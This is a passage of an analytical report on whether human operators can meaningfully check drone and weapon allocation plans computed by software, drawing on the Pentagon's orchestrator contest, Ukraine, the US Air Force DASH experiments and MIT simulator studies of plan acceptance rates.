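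How much the software decides depends on the order. Breaking Defense quotes an example from the contest guidance, "place crafts 1-5 in echelon left", which already specifies the vehicles. AI Spectrum India gives a broader example, an order to scan a coastline, prioritize fast-moving objects and avoid a particular zone. The software must then decide which boat or aircraft covers each stretch of coast, and how much of the search to give up when a fast boat appears.

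According to Breaking Defense, the software must also adapt its plan to new information without waiting for instructions, because jamming or terrain may block the radio link. The guidance requires it to show operators a realistic picture of their communications and of what the vehicles are doing on their own, "preventing false assumptions of control". This is sensible because an operator who wrongly believes that a stop command will get through may take risks they would otherwise avoid. However, an operator who knows the link is down still cannot control the vehicles.

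Donovan also wanted the human to have "a clear understanding of what the system is doing and why". An operator could understand a plan while watching it unfold, without having approved it. Neither the January nor the November announcement specifies whether the operator must approve the assignment of individual vehicles before they move.

Other recent systems divide the work similarly. Uncrewed Systems' *Swarm control* describes Fury, software that gives each vehicle its task and redirects supporting vehicles in real time when one of them identifies the target, while a human supervises throughout. In June 2026, Australian, American and British soldiers tested drone swarms on Salisbury Plain in England. One of the Australian soldiers told the Australian Department of Defence (2026) that the drones flew to a location and used "swarming software to break down that sector". Dividing a search area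 is also a form of allocation, and a poor division could leave a gap that the soldiers don't know about.

### Are swarms already routine in Ukraine?

Sources disagree about how widely drone swarms are used in Ukraine. *Drone Swarms Go to War* calls autonomous swarms "a battlefield staple" there, and The Decoder's *Ukraine now uses AI-controlled drone swarms against Russian targets in military operations* describes their use as routine. But in *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, published in July 2026 by the British defence think tank RUSI, Robert Tollast writes that tests with live weapons have shown some degree of swarming, but that neither side in Ukraine has used it in combat on a meaningful scale. Tollast thinks "single operator, multi-platform" better describes current technology.

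Sources partly disagree about what counts as a swarm. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli require only coordination towards a common goal, while Tollast has in mind "collectively intelligent drones that autonomously react to new situations". Three drones that work out when each will bomb a trench would meet the first definition but might not meet Tollast's.

It is unclear from published figures how common even these small groups are. In 2025, a Ukrainian officer said that one unit had used Swarmer's software more than a hundred times over the past year, or about twice a week. SAN's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces* reported that most missions used three drones and some used up to eight, and put the total at more than 10,000 missions. A year later, Fink and Westlake gave a total of more than 100,000. If both totals count the same thing, Ukrainian units flew roughly 250 such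 missions a day between the two reports.

However, Fink and Westlake count missions that the software "supported", without separating groups from single drones. The difference could be large. Meier credits drones with Auterion's technology with 6,000 autonomous strikes in Ukraine, but Bloomberg's report makes clear that they fly there one at a time. (A spokesperson for the Ukrainian armed forces said they were unable to comment on Meier's claims.)

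It seems likely that some Ukrainian units regularly use small coordinated groups of drones and that most drone attacks are still uncoordinated. Ukraine budgeted for millions of cheap attack drones in 2025, according to The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*. Even 100,000 missions by such groups would be a small part of a drone war on that scale, so calling them a "staple" is too strong.

The timing of the allocation matters more for oversight than whether the group qualifies as a "swarm". Tollast describes one operator directing tens of long-range drones through a mission-planning app. If the app fixes each drone's target before launch, a second person could inspect the whole plan before the drones take off, but nobody can do this when the drones determine their order of attack in flight.

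In a more extreme but unconfirmed case, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, claims that ten drones cut their communications link near the town of Chasiv Yar, searched for targets and killed Russian soldiers without human approval. *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) dates the test to around mid-2024. Ukraine officially says it doesn't field such systems. If the claim is true, software chose both the targets and the drones that attacked them. The test was probably not typical of the period. An interviewee told GZERO Media, in *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, that every branch of the Ukrainian military they had spoken to wanted a human in the loop because the technology still produced too many false positives.

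### What the Washington hearing was about

On 16 September 2026, members of the US Congress heard testimony on whether people can really control military AI that works faster than they do, at the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian AI governance researcher, testified that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). She doubted that a person supervising several AI systems could recognise a wrong recommendation and intervene before it caused harm. She said AI had cut the time for some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes.

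These warnings concern target nomination, in which software proposes something or someone to attack. Ukraine's Avengers platform, for example, can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week from drone and camera footage, according to The Cipher Brief, or more than one a minute. People check the targets and allocate the munitions themselves. In Swarmer's arrangement, by contrast, a human sets the target and the software chooses how the drones attack it.

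Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists "whom to target" and "what force to use" among the life-and-death decisions in which AI is starting to be used. Evidence about how people review targets may not apply to how they review force, because the reviewer needs different information. A commander may be able to tell from a picture that a white pickup is civilian, but a picture of an enemy tank does not show that the approaching drone carries a heavier warhead than another one nearby. To notice this, the commander would need to know where the other drones are, what they carry and what else they could be doing.

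Mysyshyn's concern about time applies to both decisions. It may be more serious for allocation, because the software can send a different drone after the human has checked the target.

### The missing figures

Operating data could show how well people do these checks, but neither the companies nor the armed forces have published approval logs for these systems. There is also no public data on how often operators edit an allocation or how long they take over each decision. Fink and Westlake's total of 100,000 missions and Meier's figure of 6,000 strikes measure how much people use the software, and could be the same whether operators study every plan or approve everything at a glance.

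The rejected pickups are informative, but one incident isn't enough to calculate an error rate. That would require the number of targets the drones proposed in the trial, how many were wrong, and how many of the wrong ones the commanders accepted. Assessing allocation would also require a record of the alternatives available at the time, because the choice of drone can be poor even when the target is correct.

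Some of this data may never have existed. Small Wars Journal points out that drones with little or no data link may leave few operator logs or video recordings, which makes it harder to establish who is responsible for an unlawful attack. Armed forces also have a reason to keep any existing records secret, because an enemy who knew how long operators took to approve a strike could exploit the delay.

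The Cipher Brief recommends regular audits of how often people overrule or change the output of military AI. The Pentagon's orchestrator may make such audits easier because, according to AI Spectrum India, the contest calls for commands to be logged and auditable. The Pentagon has promised to publish the results when the contest ends, but it could name the winners without releasing any data on how operators handled the plans.

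## Can a person check an allocation they did not compute?

Mathematics and experiments give some idea of what a person can check, even without data from military operations. A plan can be wrong in three ways. The drones may be unable to carry it out, for example because one lacks the fuel. The plan may be feasible but score well below the best one. Or it may have the best possible score, but the scoring formula or the values fed into it are wrong.

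*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) describes planning software that would show how it derived each predicted outcome, so that a commander could assess whether a plan is "truly optimal". That assessment would require all three checks, each of which needs different information. An explanation of one plan also reveals little about the millions of plans the software didn't propose.

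### What a person can see

Feasibility is the easiest of these to check by looking. A supervisor can see on a map that a route crosses a no-fly zone, or on a timeline that one drone has two tasks at once. But software checks known limits more reliably than a person, and a planner normally discards plans that break them. A human reviewer is more useful for limits that nobody gave the planner, such as a crane that went up on the route that morning. The reviewer has to know about the crane to catch this, because the plan will look normal.

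A person cannot tell by looking at a plan whether it has the best score. Comparing all the one-to-one plans for ten drones and ten tasks would take a person 42 days at one plan per second without a break.

Even experienced users can struggle to spot the weak part of a plan, which might otherwise let them check it without comparing it with all the others. *Investigating Human-Computer Optimization* (Scott, Lesh and Klau, 2001) tested this with delivery schedules, in which several trucks had to serve 100 customers within time and capacity limits. Three experienced users looked at ten schedules each and tried to pick out the customers that a better schedule would move, though one objected that "that's what the computer is good at". Of the 1,000 customers, 109 qualified, so someone choosing at random would have been right 11% of the time. The users were right 16%, 19% and 9% of the time, and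 each missed at least three quarters of the customers they were looking for.

Two of the three beat chance, and they might have improved with better feedback, since the screen showed them which customers qualified but not where those customers should go. Even so, a schedule that looked fine to these users could have been much better.

### Proving that a plan is the best

For one-to-one plans, a much better way to check the score is for the planner to supply a certificate, a short list of numbers that lets anyone confirm the result without repeating the search. The list has one number for each task, which works like a price in an auction.

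In the three-drone example, the best plan scores 20. Suppose the prices of tasks 1, 2 and 3 are 3, 1 and 0. Subtracting each price from the values in that task's column leaves each drone's net gain, with the plan's pairings in bold:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 7 | **7** | 3 |
| Drone B | **6** | 4 | 4 |
| Drone C | 3 | 3 | **3** |

In each row, the number for the drone's assigned task is at least as high as any other, so no drone would gain by switching tasks. The net gains in bold add up to 16 and the prices add up to 4, for a total of 20.

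This proves that no plan can do better. The value of any pairing is the drone's net gain plus the task's price. Every one-to-one plan covers all three tasks, so the prices always add 4 points. The net gains add at most 7 for A, 6 for B and 3 for C, or 16 in total. No plan can therefore score more than 20, which is this plan's score.

With ten drones, the check takes 100 subtractions instead of millions of comparisons. A patient person could do it on paper, and a short program written by someone other than the planner's developers could do it instantly.

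The reviewer does not have to trust the software that produced the prices, because badly chosen prices can only set the ceiling too high. If every price is zero, the ceiling is the sum of the highest numbers in the three rows, 10, 9 and 6, which gives a valid but not very helpful 25. The auction described earlier ended with prices of 4.25, 2.50 and 0, which give a ceiling of 20.25. Since all the values are whole numbers, those prices also prove that 20 is the best total.

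### When the proof leaves a gap

Suitable prices always exist for one-to-one plans, but they may not exist when the value of a task depends on which other tasks the same drone does. Suppose two drones can photograph three sites, and each site can go to only one drone. Analysts need to compare sites, so a drone earns 10 points for photographing two and nothing for photographing one. The best possible total is 10, because if one drone gets two sites, only one is left for the other.

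If each site has a price of 5, a pair costs 10 and neither drone gains from it. The ceiling is the sum of the prices, 15. Lower prices would make a pair profitable for both drones, and higher prices would increase the sum, so no set of prices brings the ceiling below 15. The prices can't rule out an impossible plan in which the drones carry out half of each of the three possible pairs, for 5 points each.

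A supervisor who sees a plan worth 10 and a ceiling of 15 can be sure that the plan achieves at least two thirds of the best total. In this case the plan is already the best one, but the supervisor can't tell whether a better plan exists or the ceiling is too high.

The same difficulty arises in weapon-target assignment when a program, like the one used by Pytlak and colleagues, has to convert fractions of a weapon into whole weapons. The difference between the plan's scores before and after this step limits how far the plan can be from the best one, but it doesn't show whether the plan is the best. Nobody knows how to give a short proof of optimality for every weapon-target problem.

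A ceiling for a particular plan can still be more informative than the algorithm's general guarantee. In the three-drone example, the bundle algorithm's plan is worth 18 points. The algorithm is guaranteed to reach at least half the best total, which shows only that no plan can be worth more than 36. The prices lower that ceiling to 20.

### People who guide the search

If a plan falls short of its ceiling, more computing might find a better plan. People seem to be quite good at judging when to stop the search. In another test by Scott and colleagues, the three users watched a progress report while a program tried to improve a schedule for up to two minutes, and they could stop it at any time. On average, they stopped after just under a minute, with 74% to 81% of the improvement that the full two minutes would have produced. Stopping every search at 60 seconds would have produced 68%.

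The users could also direct the search by marking which customers the program should try to move and which trucks' routes it should leave alone. These guided searches improved 63% of the schedules, compared with 50% for searches without guidance. The guidance helped all three users during the first 30 to 40 seconds, but after two minutes only one user was still ahead of the unguided program.

Two beginners with two hours of training also improved 68% of the schedules, compared with 56% for the unguided program. On more than half of the schedules, one beginner did far better than the other, which suggests that a second reviewer could find improvements the first one misses. With five participants in all, the results are only suggestive.

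Klau, Lesh and colleagues (2009), in *Human-guided search*, report larger gains on other problems. On a delivery problem and the layout of a network diagram, an unguided program needed more than an hour, on average, to match what people achieved by guiding it for ten minutes. In another test, users packing rectangles into a strip got one percentage point closer to the optimum in about 15 minutes than the program had in two hours. But they had a target score, so they knew that their packing still fell short.

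People found it hard to guide the program on a simplified version of protein folding, and Klau and colleagues suspect this is because the geometry is unintuitive. How much people can help may therefore depend on how well a picture shows the problem. A gap between two rectangles is easy to see. On a map of a drone plan, a supervisor could see two routes crossing, but not that jamming has made a weapon less likely to succeed.

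These experiments don't support asking a supervisor to improve every plan by hand. If the planner has found the best one-to-one plan by its own scoring, the supervisor can't raise the score. For harder problems, ten minutes of guidance may be practical before a mission but is rarely possible once the drones are in the air. Computers have also become much faster since 2009, so an unguided program would now need far less than an hour to match the guided result.

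### Whether the score is the right one

No certificate can show that the values in the table are correct. Suppose rain has made drone B's camera much less useful at task 1, so the true value there is 5 instead of 9. The 20-point plan is then worth 16, less than the greedy plan's 18. The certificate would still pass, because the check uses the same wrong value as the planner.

The formula can also leave out something that matters. Klau and colleagues point out that such programs typically solve only an approximation of the problem their users care about, and that people often know more than they can specify in advance. This is a good reason to involve a person, but that person needs more information than the plan contains. In the earlier example of the two radar sites, the reviewer must notice the block of flats and know that the formula ignores it.

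A person can't detect a planner's wrong assumption from figures that depend on it. *Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams* (Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich, 2026) presents a cockpit display that compares drone plans by expected success and risk. The display has not yet been tested with fighter pilots. If a plan's expected success depends on wrongly assuming good weather, the displayed percentage will be too high.

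It would help to tell the reviewer how far off a value can be before another plan becomes better. In the three-drone example, the best plan is worth 11 points plus B's value on task 1, which is set at 9. The best plans without that pairing are worth 18, so no other plan beats it as long as B's value is at least 7. A reviewer may not know whether 9 is exactly right, but may well know whether rain could bring it below 7.

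### The DASH experiments

In 2025, the US Air Force compared human and software planning in three experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Teams of programmers spent about two weeks building tools for battle managers, the staff who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation. The scenarios involved aircraft, ships, satellites and missile batteries instead of drone swarms, but they raised the same problem of checking a computed plan.

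DASH-1, held in April, focused on determining which actions are possible, permitted and desirable. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that decisions took a seventh of the time with the tools, and that the tools generated three times as many valid solutions with an error rate similar to the humans'. The battle managers worked through a scenario without the tools before doing a similar one with them, so practice may account for some of the gain.

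DASH-2, in July, was closest to drone allocation, because the software had to match available weapons to already identified targets. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Major General Robert Claude said the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while staff produced three in about 16 minutes. If staff then spent a minute and a half checking each of the ten plans, the review would take 15 minutes, almost as long as they took to make three themselves.

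A reviewer would have needed to check the plans, because some wouldn't have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, a general gives the example of an infrared-guided weapon chosen without regard to cloudy weather. Such a plan could look sensible on a map, with a real target and a weapon in range. A reviewer would catch the mistake only by knowing how the weapon finds its target and what the weather is like there.

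Some of the errors had a common cause. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) reports that Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team behind the experiments, said one company's recommendations were valid about 70% of the time and that a single change to its algorithm would have raised this to more than 90%. One flaw therefore caused roughly two thirds of that company's invalid recommendations. A reviewer who knew about the flaw could check every plan for it, but others could miss it repeatedly. Developers would probably find such a flaw sooner by testing the software on many cases than by having staff review plans one at a time.

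Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At ten seconds per solution, one person would need almost 17 hours to check the output of one tool. The software ranked its solutions, so a battle manager could look at only the first few, but would then be relying on its scores to put good solutions at the top.

In DASH-3 in September, American, Canadian and British staff competed against the software on harder problems, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, against 48% of the humans' plans. The humans took about 19 minutes and the software less than one.

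The comparison favoured the software. It set the best tool against typical human performance, and the Air Force did not publish results for the other tools. In an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, Ohlund said the organisers had deliberately taken staff outside their normal training and put them under stress. The staff had to absorb about 20 pages of documents and often forgot or misremembered them, while the developers of the best tool had converted all of that material into a form their software could use. The 48% figure is therefore weak evidence of how experienced staff would perform on familiar problems.

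### Who judged the plans?

Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense explains who judged the DASH-3 plans, what made a plan viable or how long the judging took. This is a serious omission because the judges had the same task a human supervisor would have. If specialists spent a day going through the plans with reference books, the results suggest that people can check plans when they have enough time and knowledge, but would not show that a battle manager can do it in a minute.

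If a program judged the plans by a list of rules, it may have missed the same things as the planning software. The DASH-3 simulation could not fully model weather, so organisers added it by hand through events such as airfield closures. It is therefore unclear whether the judges would have rejected a plan that relied on an infrared weapon finding its target through cloud.

Viability is also a pass-or-fail measure, so a plan that wastes three aircraft could count the same as one that needs only one. The 97% is evidence that the best tool's plans were workable, but not that they were close to the best available.

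The organisers expected more plans than people could analyse manually, according to a solicitation on the procurement site BidNet Direct that was apparently for DASH-3. The solicitation's core questions were how many decisions the human-machine team missed, how fast and accurate the team was, and how confident the operator was in its solution. They did not include how often the operator would recognise a bad plan. Confidence is a poor substitute for that measure, because an operator can be confident in a plan with a hidden flaw.

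Later experiments have given reviewers more to check. In May 2026, the Air Force linked three tools from different developers, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026). One identified things that needed a response, another matched forces to them, and the last produced plans. If each tool were right 90% of the time and their errors were independent, all three would be right only 73% of the time. One battle manager said the team could now complete five or six jobs in the time one used to take, 50 minutes to an hour. That leaves about ten minutes per job, including any review.

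### Are poor planners also poor checkers?

General Claude concluded from DASH-2 that, "for the foreseeable future", a human would have to make sure the plans were viable. But the DASH-3 results suggest that people whose own plans were viable less than half the time may not be able to catch the rare mistakes of software that is right 97% of the time.

Checking a plan can be much easier than making one, as the certificate for the three-drone example shows. It can also require less memory, because a planner has to remember what every missile and jammer in the briefing can do, while a reviewer only has to look up the ones in the plan. Staff who forgot half the briefing might therefore still check plans well if they had the documents and enough time to use them.

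Missing knowledge makes it harder both to plan an allocation and to check one. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, one of the battle managers in DASH-2, told DefenseScoop that they weren't trained to make full use of other services' systems. Someone who doesn't know what a Navy destroyer can do will struggle to include one in a plan, and may not notice when the software uses one badly. Because the errors are subtle, a check is more necessary, but a hurried person is also less likely to do it well.

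Researchers could measure directly how well people check allocations by giving reviewers a mix of good plans and plans with known flaws, then counting how many flawed plans they catch and how many good ones they reject. The published DASH results include neither figure, so only a worked example is possible here.

Suppose software produces 100 plans, 70 of them viable, and a reviewer rejects two thirds of the unviable plans and a tenth of the viable ones. The reviewer would then stop 20 unviable plans and 7 viable ones. If staff replaced those 27 with their own plans, and 48% of these were viable, the number of viable plans would rise from 70 to about 76.

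Out of 100 plans from software that is right 97% of the time, the same reviewer would stop 2 bad plans and about 10 good ones. Replacing those 12 with human plans would reduce the number of viable plans from 97 to about 93. These figures count all bad plans equally, so the check could still be worthwhile if the two it stopped would have killed civilians and the bad human replacements would only have failed.

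The result also depends on what happens after a rejection. If the reviewer took the software's next suggestion instead of asking staff for a new plan, and 97% of those suggestions were viable too, about 99 of the 100 plans would be viable. But this assumes that the next suggestion doesn't have the same flaw. If the software doesn't account for cloud, its second choice may be another infrared weapon.

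## How often do operators accept an allocation plan unchanged?

A reviewer who recognises a bad plan still has to reject or change it. To measure how often reviewers do so, researchers can count unmodified acceptances, which are plans the operator approves without changes. In the best-documented experiments on unmanned vehicles, people who reviewed a proposed plan left its task list unchanged about 70% of the time. But in the main experiment, most participants didn't consistently review the plans when the software asked them to.

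These experiments took place at MIT more than ten years ago. They are still useful because the simulator recorded every action the operators took, and armed forces and drone companies have not published logs of this kind.

### The OPS-USERS test bed

Cummings and colleagues used the OPS-USERS simulator for the search mission described earlier. One operator supervised four vehicles, one of them armed.

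The comparison screen shows the current plan as a grey shape, the planner's proposal as a green one and the operator's edited version as a blue one. The more colour a shape contains, the more area the vehicles would search and the more tasks they would take on. The operator can accept the proposal, accept the edited version, or cancel and keep the current plan.

This makes plans easy to compare at a glance, but the operator approves only the list of tasks. Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012), in *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, call this list the strategic-level plan. They distinguish it from the tactical-level plan, which assigns the vehicles and can change without the operator's approval. An operator who accepts every list unchanged may therefore never have considered which vehicle should do a task.

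The operator also approves each weapon launch separately, but this step did not prevent every mistake. *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles* (Clare, 2013) reports a later experiment with 96 missions on the same simulator. In 14 of them, the operator destroyed a friendly target or one that the rules did not yet allow them to attack.

### Nine participants out of 31

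In the experiment by Cummings and colleagues, 31 people trained for about half an hour each and then completed three ten-minute missions. A light and a sound alerted them when the planner had a better plan. The alerts came every 30 seconds in one mission, every 45 seconds in another and every two minutes in the third.

The researchers had told participants to look at the new plan each time, but only nine consistently did. The other 22 ignored some or all of the prompts, although they could still open the comparison screen at any time. Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, associate ignoring the prompts with higher workload and poorer results.

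The nine reviewers disagreed with about 30% of the proposed plans and used the editing tool to make slightly different ones. Three missions at these intervals would produce about 38 prompts per person, so the 30% figure is based on roughly 340 plans, but nine people are too few to show how much operators differ from one another.

The 70% that they left unchanged is also a share of only the plans they reviewed, not all the plans the software offered. If the other 22 participants had ignored every prompt, only about 20% of prompts would have led to a plan being accepted unchanged. The real share was probably higher, since some of the 22 responded part of the time. An acceptance rate can therefore depend heavily on whether researchers count ignored plans.

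### Did the changes help?

Cummings and colleagues compared the nine reviewers with one "perfectly obedient" operator, who completed 27 missions. This operator opened every plan when prompted and accepted it unchanged, usually within half a second.

The reviewers found over 20% more targets than the obedient operator at every prompting interval, and up to 50% more at one of them. They also searched up to 30% more area when prompts came every 30 or 45 seconds. With two minutes between prompts, the difference in area disappeared because the obedient operator's vehicles had more time to search between plans. The researchers detected no improvement in tracking, which the software already did 79% to 99% of the time. They also found no significant difference in the number of hostile targets destroyed.

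When a vehicle had spare time, it planned a search path only four waypoints ahead, because the computation grows exponentially with the length of the path. It could therefore keep searching nearby while a distant corner of the map remained unexplored. A person could help by spotting the gap on the map and creating a search task there.

The armed drone left less room for improvement because it just followed each hostile target until it had permission to fire. With only one armed drone, the experiment provides little evidence about whether people can improve the pairing of several armed drones with several targets.

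Even the gains in searching may not have come from editing the proposed plans, because the reviewers could also create as many search tasks as they wanted, while the obedient operator never created any. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of changing the planner's proposal from the effect of giving it new places to search.

Clare's analysis of another experiment suggests that the search tasks mattered more, at least for the area covered. Thirty people each completed two 20-minute missions, and Clare grouped the 60 missions by how much area the vehicles had searched. Operators created an average of 4.4 search tasks every two minutes in the 11 best missions, compared with 2.4 in the 26 worst. Operators in the best missions also opened new plans more often and spent less time on each. The rate at which operators tried to edit plans did not differ significantly.

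Clare then built a computer model of how people work with the planner. A simplified version without direct edits to the plan still closely reproduced the area searched over time. This is further evidence that edits contributed little to area coverage, although a model can fit the data well even if it omits something that affects the result.

The cause of the larger gain, in targets found, is less clear. When Clare grouped the missions by targets found instead, operators' actions did not differ significantly between the best and worst missions. Editing plans may have helped people find targets, but neither experiment isolated its effect. A fairer test would let both groups create search tasks but let only one group edit the plans.

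### How far do these results apply?

The comparison by Cummings and colleagues probably overstates how much a typical operator would add. The researchers selected the nine reviewers because they had followed the instructions, and these nine performed significantly better than the other participants. They also played video games more than average, and none had military experience. People who follow instructions in an experiment may also be more motivated or more skilled, so telling everyone to review the plans might not produce the same gains.

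Using one operator who accepted every plan kept reaction times consistent, but it also made the results depend on one person. Another operator who did the same might have achieved different results by doing the remaining work, such as identifying targets, faster or slower.

The missions also lasted only ten minutes, which is too short to show whether people stop checking plans after several hours of routine approvals. Each operator had four vehicles and could keep track of them individually, which would be much harder with 50. The simulation assumed that vehicles could not be destroyed, so operators never had to review a plan made after losing one.

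Clare's later experiment avoids the selection problem because it included 48 people, mostly students and researchers at MIT, regardless of how they handled the plans. Their vehicles searched 63.0% of the area on average, compared with 56.2% in a mission where the operator accepted every plan. This 12% gain is much smaller than the 30% that the nine reviewers achieved at best.

The participants did better than the obedient operator in 80 of the 96 missions and worse in the other 16, so an operator who intervenes can also make the result worse. The best mission covered 85% of the area, so a good operator could increase coverage a lot.

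However, the benchmark was a single mission, run under the conditions of the previous experiment. If that mission had covered 60% of the area, the average gain would have been only 5%. The result is therefore better evidence that operators vary widely than of exactly how much they add.

Better software could also reduce the gain. Clare cites earlier work showing that a centralised algorithm that plans searches across the whole map can improve on the short-sighted one. Such an algorithm would do some of what the human contributed in these experiments. People may still help in other ways, such as responding to information the planner lacks, but the 50% gain is not a reliable guide to how much they would improve a modern planner's results.

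### What other experiments measured

In the 30-person experiment, operators tried to add a task to 17% of the proposed plans at the start of a mission. The share had risen to about 33% after five minutes and stayed roughly level for the rest of the mission. This rise, which a single average would hide, could mean that people need a few minutes to learn where the planner falls short.

These are attempts, so the share of plans that operators actually changed may have been lower. The planner rejected tasks that didn't fit, and the operator might then have accepted the original proposal.

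The apparent 67% rate of unmodified acceptance in this experiment is too high because it accounts only for attempts to add a task. Operators could also change the weights in the planner's objective function, and they did so about half the time in the second half of the mission. If both percentages refer to the same plans, operators left between 17% and 50% of proposals unchanged. The lower figure assumes that they never used both methods on the same plan, and the higher one assumes that they changed the weights every time they tried to add a task.

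These rates can't capture some disagreements. In the 48-person experiment, 35% of participants wrote that they would have liked to assign vehicles to certain tasks themselves because they disagreed with the planner's choice. They could accept or change the list of tasks but could not choose the vehicle for each one, so the rates would not reflect an objection to sending the boat instead of the drone.

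In an urban rescue simulation that Clare also analysed, pairs of operators supervised 24 robots searching a building for 34 victims. The robots followed the planner's routes without needing approval, and an operator could take manual control of one robot at a time. There was therefore no acceptance rate to measure, but the researchers could count how often operators intervened.

Operators spent more time on manual control in later trials, and many said afterwards that the planner had sent robots back to places already explored. Operators found significantly fewer victims in the missions with the fewest interventions than in the others, but they found no more in the missions with the most interventions than in those with a moderate number.

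In *A Study of Human-Agent Collaboration for Multi-UAV Task Allocation in Dynamic Environments*, Ramchurn, Fischer and colleagues let 40 participants change the allocation. The participants planned post-disaster searches with simulated drones, using a planner called max-sum. If a participant assigned a drone to a task, the planner kept that pairing and reassigned the other drones around it. When a drone dropped out, the planner proposed a new allocation, which participants could check and change before putting it into effect.

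This is closer to reviewing an allocation than anything in OPS-USERS, and it includes the loss of a drone. Participants had a lower workload and replanned better with the planner than when they allocated every task manually. This shows the planner was useful, but not whether people noticed its mistakes. Ramchurn and colleagues expected operators to follow most of its suggestions unless they understood its limitations.

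Barr, Levy and colleagues (2025), in *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration*, built software that suggests individual actions to the operator of several search-and-rescue drones, such as changing a drone's altitude. It ranks possible actions by their predicted long-term benefit, and the operator can ignore its suggestions. Teams performed significantly better with the advice than in the baseline conditions, but this doesn't show how often operators followed the advice.

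An early version of the screen put this advice and the drones' alerts in separate tabs. Operators felt pressure to respond to the many alerts and often missed important advice, so the researchers combined the two in one list. A simple count of followed suggestions would not distinguish suggestions that operators rejected from those they missed.

The table compares the main results. None of its percentages directly measures how often people accept an assignment of particular drones to particular tasks.

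| Study | Task | People | Quality of the proposals | Time allowed | Rate or closest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cummings and colleagues | Approve a task list for four vehicles | 9 selected from 31 | Better than the current plan by the planner's own score | New prompt every 30, 45 or 120 seconds | About 30% changed, 70% unchanged |
| Clare, 30-person experiment | Approve a task list for four vehicles | 30, unselected | At least 5% better by the planner's own score | No fixed interval, 20-minute missions | Attempts to add a task rose from 17% to about 33% of plans |
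| Ramchurn and colleagues | Allocate drones to search tasks | 40 | Approximate solutions, not always the best | Plans available on request during the mission | Lower workload and better replanning than with manual allocation |
| Barr and colleagues | Follow or ignore advice on single actions | One operator per drone team | Actions ranked by predicted benefit | Advice during a live search | Significantly better performance than in the baseline conditions |

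The planner's own score is the only measure of plan quality in the first two rows, so the percentages don't show whether reviewers accepted the good plans and changed the poor ones.

Newer planners can produce a whole mission from a short instruction, which gives a reviewer more to check. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) describes software that turns one sentence into a reconnaissance mission for several drones. Its developers plan a user study to measure planning time, workload and error detection. If the study includes plans with known flaws, it could show how often people accept flawed plans as well as plans overall.

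## What does an acceptance rate show about oversight?

An operator who approves 95% of a planner's plans unchanged may be checking each one and finding little wrong, or may not be looking at them. The rate depends on both how good the plans are and how well the operator judges them, so on its own it is weak evidence about oversight.

An acceptance rate becomes weaker evidence about oversight as planners improve. The best tool in DASH-3 produced viable plans 97% of the time. A reviewer who never made a mistake would approve 97 of every 100 plans from that tool, only three fewer than someone who approved everything. In a log of 30 plans, there is a 40% chance that every plan was viable, in which case the two reviewers' records would be identical.

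### Reasons to approve a plan

Operators may also approve a plan because it is hard to object. The conditions for effective oversight in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) include the authority to intervene and an intervention that is feasible in the time available. Without these, an approval is weak evidence of what the operator thought of the plan.

*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (European Data Protection Supervisor, 2025) describes an algorithm that Polish job centres used between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could officially override it, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. A high acceptance rate there could have meant that advisers were doing what their managers wanted.

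In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff could stop automated debt notices to welfare recipients, but many processed them without a proper review because their performance targets rewarded volume over accuracy. The EDPS also points out that people may be afraid to override a system in case it later proves right. A drone operator who rejects a good plan and loses a target would have to explain that decision, while one who approves a bad plan can blame the software. It would therefore help to know which operators in a unit have rejected plans and what happened to those operators afterwards.

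An acceptance rate also leaves out plans that the software never proposes. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) distinguishes between following a wrong recommendation and failing to act because the software raised no alarm. If the planning software gets no warning that a drone's camera has iced over, it won't propose a replacement. If the operator also misses the problem, that mistake won't appear in the acceptance rate.

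### Four outcomes of a review

The correct responses are to accept a right plan (correct acceptance) or reject a wrong one (correct rejection). The mistakes are to accept a wrong plan (misuse) or reject a right one (disuse). Some papers, including *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), call these mistakes over-reliance and under-reliance.

Suppose a planner produces 100 plans, 80 of them right. A selective operator accepts 95% of the right plans and 40% of the wrong ones, which is 84 plans in total. A random operator who accepts 84% of the plans regardless of quality has the same acceptance rate.

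| | Selective operator | Random operator |
|---|---|---|
| Correct acceptance | 76 | 67 |
| Misuse | 8 | 17 |
| Correct rejection | 12 | 3 |
| Disuse | 4 | 13 |
| Total accepted | 84 | 84 |

Both operators have an acceptance rate of 84%, but the random operator accepts about twice as many wrong plans and rejects about three times as many right ones.

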